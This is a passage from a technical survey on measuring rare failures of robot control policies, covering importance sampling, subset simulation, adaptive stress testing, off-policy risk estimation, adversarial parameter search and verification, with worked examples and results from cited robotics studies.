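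The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from Q, where each failure counts as w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. To estimate it, the tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of episodes. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every scenario in which the policy fails.

Policy A incurs its penalty in 2% of episodes. Suppose the tester raises this chance to 50% in the simulator. Each penalty then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the estimated rate is 0.04 times the share of episodes with a penalty. An ordinary test records 1 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, so its variance per episode is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The weighted test records 0.04 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so its variance per episode is 0.04² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0004, which is 49 times smaller. Measuring the rate with a relative standard error of 10% therefore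 takes 100 episodes instead of 4,900.

This example is too easy because anyone who can calculate the weight already knows that the rate is 2%. In a real test, the tester knows how likely a disturbance is but not how the policy will respond to it. Suppose strong gusts occur in 4% of episodes, and policy C enters the hazard region in half of those but never in calm air. A tester who simulates only gusty episodes sees C enter the region about half the time and gives each failure a weight of 0.04. The arithmetic is the same as for A, but here the tester learns how C responds to gusts.

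### How a poor proposal hides failures

Simulating only gusts works because C never strays in calm air. Suppose instead that a sensor fault makes C stray in a further 1% of episodes, all of them calm, raising its true failure rate to 3%. If the tester makes 99% of test episodes gusty, a test of 100 episodes contains one calm episode on average, and only about 1% of calm episodes have the fault. In about 99% of tests, the fault never appears and the estimate is close to 2%. In the rest, a single failure with a weight of 96 raises the estimate to about 98%. The average over many tests is the correct 3%, but nearly every test gives an estimate that is too low.

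| Test episodes with a gust | Weight of a failure in a gust | Weight of a failure in calm air | Variance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (nominal) | 1 | 1 | 0.029 |
| 52% | 0.077 | 2 | 0.021 |
| 99% | 0.040 | 96 | 0.96 |

When 99% of episodes have gusts, the variance is 33 times that of an ordinary test. The 52% row is a defensive mixture of half nominal episodes and half episodes that always have a gust. If a share s of episodes comes from the targeted distribution and the rest from nominal conditions, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − s), which is 2 here. The mixture limits the harm from a badly chosen targeted distribution, but it helps little in this example because failures in calm conditions remain rare.

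Several checks can expose a poor proposal. One is that the weights of all episodes, including those without a failure, should average about 1. If the proposal puts gusts in 99% of episodes, 37% of 100-episode tests will contain no calm episode, and their average weight will be only 0.04. But another 37% will contain exactly one calm episode, which brings the average to 1.0 even though the test will almost certainly have missed the fault.

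The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², also detects those cases. It is the number of equally weighted episodes that would be about as informative. With one calm episode in 100, it is 1.1. A low value suggests a bad estimate but doesn't prove it. For example, raising policy A's penalty chance from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the effective size from about 52 per 100 episodes to 10, but also makes the estimated penalty rate nine times less variable. The tester should therefore also check how much of the estimate comes from the few heaviest failures, and repeat the test with a different proposal.

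### Guaranteed bounds from weighted tests

The binomial bounds for ordinary tests don't apply to weighted ones, because a failure no longer counts as exactly 1. Dietrich and colleagues instead adapt the empirical Bernstein bound. They calculate the mean and variance from the weighted outcomes and multiply the bound's last term, which doesn't depend on the variance, by W, the largest possible weight. (The printed theorem puts this term under the square root, but its proof doesn't.) The bound is useful only when the test finds failures. After 100 episodes without one, a mixture with W = 2 gives a 95% bound of 17%, compared with 2.95% for an ordinary test of the same size.

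Dietrich and colleagues use the bound to certify sets of starting states that a simplified model classifies as safe. Their program first searches the set for failures, concentrating where a statistical model's predictions of failure are least certain. It then defines a region around the failures, samples more heavily inside it and calculates the bound.

In one test, a car had to brake behind another. The supposedly safe set assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3, so it collided from 0.845% of the starting states. As the number of episodes grew, the weighted bound approached this rate much faster than the binomial one. The gain was small for a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million episodes, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound 1.43%, with a true rate of about 1.37%. The search had missed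 some of the failure region, which limits how many episodes importance sampling can save. Neither failure was very rare, since random testing would find one about every 118 braking episodes or 73 flights.

### A predictor trained on weaker policies

A good proposal requires knowing roughly where the policy fails, which is hard to learn when failures are very rare. Uesato and colleagues therefore learn from earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. During training, they record every starting state and whether the episode ended in failure. They then train a neural network to predict failure from the starting state, the stage of training and the amount of exploration noise. To test the finished policy, they set the stage and noise inputs to their values at the end of training.

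The predictor only has to get the relative danger of different starts right. If it overestimates the danger of every start by a factor of ten, the proposal stays the same. Early policies can therefore be useful even though they fail far more often than the final one.

The tester controls the starting state but not the other chance events in an episode, so even a dangerous start leads to failure only some of the time. Let f(x) be the probability of failure from start x. The variance of the weighted estimate depends on the proposal Q through the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x). Uesato and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that this sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x).

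Sampling starts in proportion to f(x), rather than its square root, can be no better than an ordinary test. Suppose 1% of starts fail with probability 0.25 and the rest with probability 0.0001. With the square root, 34% of test episodes begin from the dangerous starts, and the variance is 12 times lower than in an ordinary test. With f(x), 96% of episodes begin from the dangerous starts, and the variance is the same as in an ordinary test. This is because so few episodes begin from the other starts that each failure among them has a weight of 26.

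To sample from the square-root proposal, the program draws a start at random and accepts it with probability √f(x), repeating until it accepts one. Rejected starts add little time because evaluating the network is much faster than running an episode. Each failure then has a weight proportional to 1/√f(x). The exponent of ½ is adjustable, and a smaller one gives some protection if the predictor underestimates the danger of certain starts.

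### What the humanoid and driving tests found

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom had to remain standing, and it counted as fallen if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. In the other, a car had to follow a randomly shaped track without hitting a wall. To find a failure, the program generated random starts, 10,000 for the humanoid or 1,000 for the car, and ran an episode from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this process until the policy failed.

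| | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, with predictor | Driving, random testing | Driving, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 750 |

The search figures are medians over five policies, and the estimates are within a factor of three in 95% of tests. For the humanoid, finding a fall took 77 hours with random testing. With the predictor, it took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. Training the humanoid policy took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A tester who ran another 300,000 episodes of random testing would still have about a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall.

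The predictor cut the episodes needed to find a fall about 3,000-fold, but cut those needed to estimate the fall rate only 34-fold. The search ends with one fall from any dangerous pose, while a good estimate requires sampling all the dangerous poses often enough. The estimates are credible because Uesato and colleagues checked them against 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. But this check works only when failures are common enough to count in random episodes, so it can't confirm that the method would work as well for a policy that fails once in a billion episodes.

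A simpler search reruns the starts that caused failures during training, most recent first. It took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median humanoid policy, but it found none for one policy, which had apparently learned to handle those starts but not all similar ones.

The predictor also helped choose among policies. Uesato and colleagues took 50 humanoid policies from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell and so could not be ranked, and the best ones had not been identified even after 500,000 episodes. With the predictor, they quickly found falls by the weaker policies and selected a policy that fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The failure rate did not decrease steadily during training, so taking the last checkpoint would have been a poor strategy.

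All these gains depend on the assumption, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, that weaker policies fail in ways related to how the final policy fails. This is plausible for a humanoid that has to keep its balance, but less so if a policy encounters new dangers as it becomes more skilled. A car that never gets above walking speed early in training can't roll over at high speed, so the predictor would not learn about rollovers from its early failures. The predictor would then assign risky starts a low probability of failure, and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low.

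Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk in two ways. Their humanoid predictor gives higher probabilities to starts that differ from its training data, so that testing doesn't skip them. They also suggest running ordinary tests alongside the weighted ones and using the estimate from the ordinary tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

### Moving towards failure in stages

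A tester without records from weaker policies can approach the failure region gradually, as long as each episode has a graded score for how close it came to failure. For a car, this could be the largest angle to which it tilted. The cross-entropy method uses such a score to improve the proposal:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios, at first from nominal conditions, and run the policy in each.
2. Keep the worst tenth, or all the failures if they make up more than a tenth.
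3. Fit a new proposal to these scenarios, weighting each by P(x)/Q(x).
4. Repeat until failures are common, then estimate the rate by importance sampling on new episodes.

Suppose the strength of a gust follows a standard normal distribution and the car rolls over whenever it exceeds 4, which happens about once in 31,600 episodes. If the tester adjusts only the mean of the proposal and uses large batches, the mean moves from 0 to 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.2. With the last proposal, 59% of episodes end in a rollover. From another 1,000 episodes, the tester can estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 7 million episodes to reach the same precision.

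The method also needs a family of proposal distributions that can represent all the failures. If gusts from the opposite side are just as dangerous, a normal distribution centred on 4.2 will almost never produce them, and the estimate will be half the true rate. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for their tasks because they recorded only whether the policy failed. Without a graded score, the method cannot identify the worst tenth of a batch until a failure occurs, and collecting enough falls from their humanoid would have taken far more than 300,000 episodes.

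*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the cross-entropy method to rare language-model errors and uses a defensive mixture to limit the weights. It describes the best proposal as proportional to the failure probability. The square-root result shows that this is correct only if each scenario either always or never causes a failure.

Subset simulation turns one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose the car tilts beyond 20 degrees in a tenth of episodes, beyond 30 in a tenth of those, and so on through five levels, the last of which is a rollover. Then

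P(rollover) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

The program runs a batch of random scenarios and sets the first tilt threshold so that a tenth of them exceed it. To create the next batch, it makes small random changes to the disturbances in that tenth and keeps only changes that leave the tilt above the threshold. An acceptance rule keeps the scenarios in their nominal proportions. The program then raises the threshold and repeats until the threshold reaches the failure level.

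In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate that measuring a failure probability of 0.00001 with this method takes about 100,000 episodes, at 20,000 per level, instead of 10 million. If the episodes were independent, the relative standard error would be about 5%. In practice it is larger, because many scenarios in a batch are slight variations of the same few.

Multilevel splitting uses the same chain of probabilities but copies the simulation itself. When a car tilts past a threshold, the program saves the simulation's state and continues from there several times with different random disturbances. This requires a simulator that can save and restore states. It also requires some randomness after the copy, because in a standard MuJoCo task with a deterministic policy, all the copies would do the same thing.

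Both methods depend on a score that rises as failure approaches. If the score measures tilt but cars usually crash by sliding sideways, raising the tilt threshold leads the search away from most crashes. Wang, Dong and colleagues replace the hand-made score with a learned one, but their method needs labelled failures to learn from, and they tested it on image classifiers and language models.

### Searching for the most likely failure

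Adaptive stress testing treats the choice of disturbances as a reinforcement learning problem. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, summarizes its aim as finding the most likely failure trajectories. A second policy, the adversary, chooses a disturbance at each step and receives the log-probability of that disturbance as a reward. It also receives a large reward if the tested policy fails. If an episode ends without a failure, the adversary receives a penalty based on how far the tested policy was from failing.

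The log-probabilities in the adversary's reward discourage it from relying on extremely unlikely events. Suppose a car rolls over after either one gust with probability 0.0001 or ten weaker gusts in a row, each with probability 0.1. The single gust adds −9.2 to the adversary's reward, while the ten gusts add −23 because their joint probability is 10^−10. The adversary therefore learns to use the single gust.

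This search requires control over the disturbances and a model of how likely they are, but no access to the tested policy's parameters. It produces an example of a failure, which an engineer can replay and study. The probability of that example isn't the failure rate, because many other disturbance sequences may also cause failures. If the search finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the adversary may have learned poorly.

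### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value methods estimate a rare failure without producing one. They need a continuous measurement that reaches the failure level, such as the largest contact force in an episode. The tester chooses a high threshold u, records how far episodes exceed it, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. The chance of exceeding a higher level x is then

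P(X > x) = P(X > u) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the bracketed term becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ). Statistical theory supports this shape for many distributions if u is high enough.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes exceed 100 newtons, σ is 20, and damage begins at 200 newtons. With ξ = 0, the estimated chance of damage is 0.05 × e^(−5), or about 1 in 3,000. With ξ = 0.2 it is 1 in 640, and with ξ = −0.2 it is zero, because the largest possible force is then 200 newtons. The standard error of ξ estimated from 50 excesses is about 0.14, so the data can hardly distinguish between these answers.

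The extrapolation also assumes that the same process produces both moderate and extreme values. If a robot usually bumps into things gently but occasionally loses a sensor and drives into a wall, the two kinds of collision come from different processes, and the gentle bumps provide no information about the crashes. The method would fail for Policy A because its episodes without a penalty all return exactly 100, which leaves no near misses to extrapolate from.

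### Importance sampling on the Go2 robot

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a learned risk score to train and test policies for the Go2, a four-legged robot, in the MuJoCo simulator. At each step, the program places a bump or a hollow in the robot's path, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. A small network scores each combination by the risk of failure. The network learns from the policy's own episodes, in which the last four steps before a failure are labelled as dangerous.

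If the highest score exceeds 0.3, the program chooses terrain in proportion to the scores 99% of the time and uniformly the other 1%. If no score exceeds 0.3, it always chooses uniformly, as in nominal conditions. The scores rank risks but aren't accurate probabilities. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights use the recorded probability of each choice.

In about 120,000 weighted episodes for each policy, the original policy had an estimated failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000 and the improved one 1.47 in 10,000. Failures included falls, hard contacts, getting stuck and reaching the end of the course too late. An ordinary test of the same size would contain about 43 failures by the original policy. The weighted test contained at least 681, the number of episodes in which the original policy failed and the improved one succeeded. In another 335 episodes, the original policy succeeded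 and the improved one failed.

Finding 16 times as many failures doesn't make the estimate 16 times as precise, because the weights vary. An episode's weight is the product of the weights at each of its steps. Over 30 steps, a weight of 0.8 at every step gives 0.001, while a weight of 1.2 gives 237. The 1% mixture limits the weight of a single step to 100, but two such steps multiply to 10,000. He and colleagues therefore stop targeting risky terrain if an episode's accumulated weight fails a preset check.

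The same study also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, it estimates failure rates of 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved one (1.3% to 6.6%). The effective sample size was only 12.44. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which can't account for kinds of failure that never appeared in the 50 trials.

The study also uses the same network to select training scenarios, determine when the improved policy should take over from the original, and choose test scenarios. If the network misses a danger, the policy will get little training on it, the original policy may stay in control, and the test will seldom include it. A separate batch of random episodes, or a proposal from an independently trained predictor, would be a stronger check on the improvement.

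### Mapping the boundary of failure

Kim's *ROBOGATE* uses extra simulation runs to map where a robot arm starts to fail. It first ran a scripted pick-and-place controller 10,000 times on each of two arms, varying properties such as the object's mass and friction. It then divided each continuous property's range into ten bins and found the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%. Another 10,000 runs with one of the arms, a Franka Panda, concentrated on those bins.

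A statistical model trained on the combined Franka data gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4% when trained on the uniform runs alone. The combined data contained twice as many runs, which may explain some of the gain. Kim also reports 75.4% for 20,000 uniform runs, the same figure as for the initial 10,000, so it is unclear how much the choice of scenarios helped. The resulting formula for the boundary also needs checking, because it gives a friction coefficient of 0.82 for a 50% chance of success with a 1-kilogram object, while the paper states 0.62.

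The controller failed in two-thirds of the uniform Franka runs, so the study does not test a search for rare failures. For a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes, every bin would have a success rate close to 100%, leaving no boundary to refine. The 48.6% success rate in the combined data also depends on where the program placed its runs. Without weights and a realistic distribution of objects, it can't be used to estimate how often the controller would succeed in use.

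### Reweighting episodes from another policy

Sometimes the tester can't run the new policy at all but has recordings from an older one. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses importance sampling to estimate the new policy's entire return distribution from such recordings. Each logged episode receives the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂)] × …

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action in that state, and β(a|s) is the probability under the old policy. The estimated chance of a return of at most ν is the total weight of the logged episodes with such returns, divided by the number of episodes. Once this curve is known for every ν, the tester can calculate CVaR, a quantile or any other statistic from it. The paper also builds a confidence band around the whole curve, then finds the lowest CVaR of any distribution within the band.

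Suppose the old policy took the short route in 100 of 1,000 logged episodes and a detour in the rest. Policy A always takes the short route, so each short-route episode gets a weight of 10 and each detour gets a weight of 0. If two of the short-route episodes ended in a penalty, policy A's estimated penalty rate is 10 × 2/1,000 = 2%. The 1,000 episodes give only as much information about that rate as 100 tests of policy A would.

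If 110 episodes happened to take the short route, the weights would add up to 1,100 and the estimated probabilities to 1.1. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) discusses this problem for tasks with a single decision. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, so that the estimated probabilities add up to 1.

The weights become extremely uneven in long continuous-control episodes. Suppose both policies add normal noise with the same standard deviation to a single action, and their average actions differ by a tenth of that standard deviation at each of 1,000 steps. The effective sample size is then the number of episodes divided by about e^10, so about 22,000 recorded episodes provide as much information as one test episode. If the new policy is deterministic, it will almost never choose exactly the logged action, and its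 episode weights will practically all be zero.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reduces the variance by using a model of the task to predict the return distribution and the weighted recordings to correct the model's errors. The paper reports lower error than importance sampling alone on benchmark problems. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library, implements both kinds of estimator, as well as versions that divide by the sum of the weights.

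None of these estimators provides information about a region the recordings never enter. If the old policy always took the detour, every logged episode has a weight of zero for policy A, and the penalty rate on the short route remains unknown. A model can still estimate that rate, but only by extrapolating from other places.

The gap is harder to notice if the new policy enters the region only occasionally. Suppose the old policy never strayed, while policy C does the same thing in 98% of episodes and strays in the other 2% because of its random actions. Every logged episode then has a weight of 0.98, so the total estimated probability is also 0.98, and the missing 2% indicates that the logs leave something out. Dividing by the sum of the weights raises the total to 1 and hides this evidence, so the normalized estimate is that policy C never incurs a penalty.

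## What happens when conditions change or are chosen against the policy?

CVaR under nominal conditions describes the bad luck that those conditions already contain, such as an awkward starting position or an unusually strong gust. If a robot moves to a slippery floor or carries a heavier load, its episodes follow a different distribution, and its average episode may be worse than the worst tenth was before. To cover such changes, a tester chooses a set of conditions, runs the frozen policy under each one and reports the lowest result:

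worst case = lowest J(π, c) over all conditions c in the set

J(π, c) is the mean return of policy π under condition c, but the tester can use the CVaR of the return instead. The table gives the mean and then the CVaR at 0.1 for each of the three invented policies. On the icy detour, B's return is −400 in half of its episodes.

| Condition | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 90 / 0 | 85 / 85 | 90 / 0 |
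| Penalty on 10% of A's crossings | 50 / −400 | 85 / 85 | 90 / 0 |
| Wind that doubles C's straying | 90 / 0 | 85 / 85 | 80 / −100 |
| Ice on B's detour | 90 / 0 | −157.5 / −400 | 90 / 0 |

If the set of conditions excludes ice, B has the highest worst-case mean (85) and A has the lowest (50). Adding ice moves B to last place, although the policy is the same. A worst-case figure is therefore meaningful only together with the set of conditions it was computed over.

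### CVaR as a limited change in probabilities

CVaR is itself a worst case over a set of changes. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use its dual form, in which an adversary changes how likely each episode is:

CVaR_α(R) = min E[wR], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α for every episode and E[w] = 1

A weight w of 3 makes an episode three times as likely. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make an episode at most 10 times as likely. It does the most harm to policy A by raising the chance of a penalty from 0.02 to 0.2, which lowers the chance of an ordinary episode from 0.98 to 0.8. The mean return is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, which equals A's CVaR.

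A's mean return therefore stays at or above 0 under any change that makes no episode more than ten times as likely. The more dangerous region in the table meets this condition because it makes penalties only five times as likely. A's mean return there is 50. But the guarantee covers only the mean. If 20% of episodes end in a penalty, every episode in the worst tenth returns −400.

CVaR also doesn't account for events that never happen under nominal conditions, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero. B's CVaR is 85 at every α, but its mean on ice is −157.5. In the standard MuJoCo tasks, where only the starting state is random, CVaR covers changes in how often each starting state occurs but not changes in the physics, because with less friction the same starting state leads to an episode that was impossible before.

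The limit applies to the whole episode, so small changes at every step can also exceed it together. Suppose gusts occur independently, with a 1% chance at each of 1,000 steps. If the chance doubles to 2%, a typical episode has 20 gusts, and any particular sequence with 20 gusts becomes 2^20 × (0.98/0.99)^980 ≈ 50 times as likely. CVaR at 0.1 gives no guarantee against that change.

Foffano and colleagues use the dual form to train policies. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into data in small steps, generates whole episodes. They steer it towards low returns by weighting each episode by roughly exp(−kR). The constant k must be chosen carefully, because for policy A, k = 0.005 raises the chance of a penalty to about 0.2, the limit at α = 0.1, while k = 0.01 raises it to about 0.75. They report that the resulting policies coped better with altered physics than those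 trained by earlier methods. The dual form alone can't explain this, because altered physics creates new episodes and reweighting doesn't. But an imperfect generator may also produce episodes that the original environment never would.

### Ranges of mass, friction and delay

Testers commonly vary masses, friction, sensor noise, outside forces and the delay between sensing and acting. Even a short delay can matter. A cheetah running at 5 metres per second with a delay of one action, or 0.05 seconds, responds to where it was 0.25 metres ago.

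*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides ranges for physical parameters in six MuJoCo tasks, with one, two or three parameters varying per task. For example, the torso mass ranges from 0.1 to 16 in two versions of a task where a humanoid has to stand up. The paper distinguishes a static adversary, which chooses one set of parameters and keeps it, from a dynamic adversary, which can choose again at every step after observing the state and the policy's action. If both choose from the same range, the dynamic adversary can do at least as much harm as the static one. It could remove friction just as a foot lands and restore it afterwards. A real floor's friction doesn't respond to the robot like this, so a static adversary is usually the better model for floors, while a dynamic one may suit a person who is trying to knock the robot over.

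Some tests average a policy's return over a range of conditions, which can hide poor performance in one of them. If a policy earns 100 under each of 99 conditions and −400 under one, its average is still 95. Domain randomization, a training method that draws new physical parameters at random, also optimizes this average.

### Grid, random and adversarial search

A grid tests every combination of a few values of each parameter. With ten values per parameter and 100 episodes per combination, two parameters require 10,000 episodes and six require 100 million. A grid can also miss a narrow band of failures between two neighbouring values, such as speeds at which the robot's legs resonate.

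Random search scales better because the number of draws it needs depends on the size of the failing region, not directly on the number of parameters. As with clean test episodes, if 1% of the allowed conditions cause failure, it takes 299 draws to bring the chance of missing them all below 5%. This assumes the policy fails reliably under those conditions. If it fails only occasionally, each condition needs many episodes.

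Adversarial search uses earlier results to choose the next conditions. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which tests a cloud of candidate conditions, then moves and reshapes the cloud around those with the lowest returns. The paper also tries a plain grid, to check whether CMA-ES finds bad enough conditions. The search varied mass, friction and, in some experiments, a third parameter. It worked poorly on Ant, the four-legged figure. The paper suggests that almost zero mass and friction make Ant's movement chaotic, so the returns are too noisy to guide the search.

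A limited search makes the worst case look better than it is, but noisy measurements can make it look worse. Suppose policy A's penalty rate is 2% under all 100 conditions, and the tester runs ten episodes under each. The chance that at least one condition produces two or more penalties is 80%. That condition's measured mean would be 0 or lower, although the true mean is 90 under every condition. Rerunning the worst condition on new episodes corrects this error, as it does for a chosen checkpoint.

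### Tests with Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which a program can disturb the policy's observations, its actions or the environment. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or at intervals. The table summarizes some of the paper's experiments.

| Task | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Gaussian noise in observations or actions, standard deviation 0.1 or 0.15 | Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, especially for policies trained without it |
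| Ant | Gravity varying between 9.81 and 19.62, wind between 0.8 and 1.2 | OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did much worse than in constant conditions |
| Ant | Observation noise between 0.2 and 0.8, at intervals of 100 or 500 steps | Noise chosen by a language model lowered returns more than uniform noise from the same range |
| Walker2d | Gaussian noise in actions or observed costs, standard deviation 0.15 or 0.3 | CRPO, a constrained algorithm, deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO, another constrained algorithm, held up better |

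The language model received the current observation and the current and previous rewards, with an instruction to alter the observation slightly if the reward had risen. Its success against the policy is evidence that some changes within the allowed range do more harm than random noise. A program trained specifically to attack the policy might do even more harm, so the language model may not have found the worst case.

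Most of these experiments applied the disturbance during both training and testing, so they measure how well an algorithm learns in difficult conditions. The cheetah experiments also included policies trained without noise and then tested with it, which is the relevant test for a finished policy. Gu and colleagues plot average returns and don't report a tail statistic for any of these tests, so a drop could mean that the robot runs a little more slowly in every episode or that it occasionally falls.

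The physical size of the noise also varies within a single experiment. A standard deviation of 0.1 is about 6 degrees for an angle in radians and 0.1 metres per second for a speed. To represent a particular sensor, a tester has to set the noise separately for each measurement.

### Implausible failures and failed searches

Almost any walking robot falls if the floor has no friction, so a tester learns little about the policy from such a fall. A series of small disturbances can be just as unrealistic. Suppose an adversary gives a robot 100 equally strong pushes, each to the left or right. Random pushes would mostly cancel out, and their total would have a standard deviation of 10 pushes. An adversary that always pushes left reaches a total of 100, which random pushes would match with a probability of about 1 in 10^30. A tester who finds such a failure should report its nominal probability,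 which adaptive stress testing uses in its search.

Another useful figure is the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. If a robot will walk on floors with friction between 0.4 and 0.9, it has a wide margin if it falls only below 0.1, but if it falls at 0.38, a slightly dusty floor may be enough to make it fall. The tester should also check whether any policy could have succeeded under the failing condition, for example by training one specifically for it.

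A search may find no failure because the search itself was poor. The adversary may have trained for too short a time, or it may have settled on one kind of push when a different kind would have caused a failure. Zouitine and colleagues note that gradient-based training of a policy against an adversary can stop at a point that doesn't solve the worst-case problem. They describe a method that reduces this risk by using several adversaries. A tester can also check the search by running it on a deliberately weakened policy. If it misses the known weakness, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that there are none.

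An adversarial search also doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the rule of three doesn't apply to 1,000 conditions that an optimizer chose from one corner of the range.

### Reachability analysis and neural-network verification

Reachability analysis bounds all of a policy's behaviour within a mathematical model, whereas a search examines only some of it. The calculation starts with the set of failure states and repeatedly adds every state from which an allowed disturbance could move the robot into the set in one step, until there are no more to add. In the model, a robot that starts outside the final set can never fail. To test a finished policy, the calculation uses the policy's own action at each step, while other versions assume the safest available action.

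A car heading toward a wall at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so it will crash if the wall is closer than that. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres. If it brakes at only 3, as in the simulated braking test of Dietrich and colleagues, it needs 16.7 metres. A proof based on the higher rate would be mathematically correct but would certify as safe some starting positions from which a car that brakes at the lower rate crashes.

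Most robots have too many state variables for this calculation. A common version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, usually stores a value for every point on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the braking car needs 10,000 values. The cheetah has 18 variables, including its horizontal position, so it would need 10^36. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* that the method becomes intractable in high dimensions and that some researchers approximate it with reinforcement learning. A neural-network approximation loses the guarantee unless someone also verifies the network.

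A search can miss failures, so finding none doesn't prove that a policy is safe. Neural-network verification instead calculates limits on a network's outputs for a whole range of inputs. A simple method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, layer by layer. The true outputs always lie within these limits, but the limits can be very loose. Suppose a network subtracts a value between 0 and 1 from an identical copy. The result is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies as unrelated gives limits of −1 and 1. Verifying a moving robot also requires passing these limits through a model of its body at every step, so the looseness accumulates. After many steps, the calculated range may include a fall even if the policy never falls, so a failed verification is not evidence of danger.

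Johansson and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation and falls between a search and a proof. In their simulated task, one robot arm hands a box to another, and the box's mass and friction are uncertain. The program runs the whole task once with typical values and identifies two critical moments, one for slipping and one for overloading a motor. It then simulates a single step from each moment for 48 × 48 = 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. This takes 4,608 single steps instead of 2,304 complete episodes.

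The program scores each result from 0 (safe) to 1 (at the limit) and averages the scores, weighting each by the probability of its combination. Because no score is negative, this average can't be lower than the probability of reaching the limit. An average below 0.05 therefore implies a probability below 5% at that moment, ignoring any error from gaps between grid points. The calculation starts every combination from the state reached with typical values, although a much heavier box might have slipped earlier or reached the handover in a different position.

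### The argument for probabilistic guarantees

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that researchers should stop trying to prove that complex robots and self-driving cars never fail, because such a guarantee has to hold in every possible scenario. They propose instead proving that the failure rate, with each scenario weighted by how often it occurs, is below a threshold, and lowering that threshold as the system improves.

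The paper argues against requiring absolute guarantees because existing methods need enormous amounts of computation and give overly cautious answers when the AI model and its surroundings are complex. It also rejects simulation alone as evidence, because differences between simulated and real conditions can make the risk look too low. A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures, so researchers can establish it with statistics. Society already accepts limits on failure rates for other machines, and the paper cites thresholds of 10^−9 per flight hour for aircraft and 10^−4 per item for robots that handle objects.

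Some of these thresholds are much easier to confirm by testing than others. By the rule of three, a robot arm would need to handle about 30,000 items without a failure to support a failure rate below 10^−4, which takes 83 hours at ten seconds per item. An aircraft would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or 340,000 years, so its guarantee has to rest largely on models and on tests of its parts.

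The argument is a convincing reason not to demand perfection, but real conditions are still hard to describe. The failure rate depends on how often each scenario occurs, and a bound calculated with the wrong frequencies may be false. He, Fan and colleagues suggest using recorded data for things that don't react to the system, such as the weather, and assuming the worst reasonable behaviour from people who do react. This narrows the problem, but someone still has to decide what behaviour is reasonable. A delivery robot could also meet its threshold for average failure rate while failing every time it crosses one particular road. Absolute guarantees remain useful for simpler parts, such as a device that limits the robot's speed.

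### Fast driving with a real car

Tests on a physical robot avoid simulator errors, but they are slow and a failure can damage the robot, so most published tests are small. Stachowicz and Levine tested a one-tenth-scale car on an outdoor figure-eight course marked by GPS checkpoints. RACER, their risk-averse algorithm, starts with a low speed limit and raises it only when its predictions of the worst outcomes stay good. The table compares it with soft actor-critic (SAC). The real car fails if it collides or rolls over, the simulated car if it rolls over, and the cheetah if it doesn't stay upright.

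| Test | Algorithm | Failures during training | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | SAC | 4, of which 2 above 2 m/s | 2.92 |
| Real car | RACER | 2, none above 2 m/s | 3.32 |
| Simulated car, bumpy ground | SAC | 363 | 4.23 |
| Simulated car, bumpy ground | RACER | 100 | 4.59 |
| Simulated cheetah | SAC | 152 | 7.67 |
| Simulated cheetah | WCSAC | 14 | 0.03 |
| Simulated cheetah | RACER | 11 | 9.61 |

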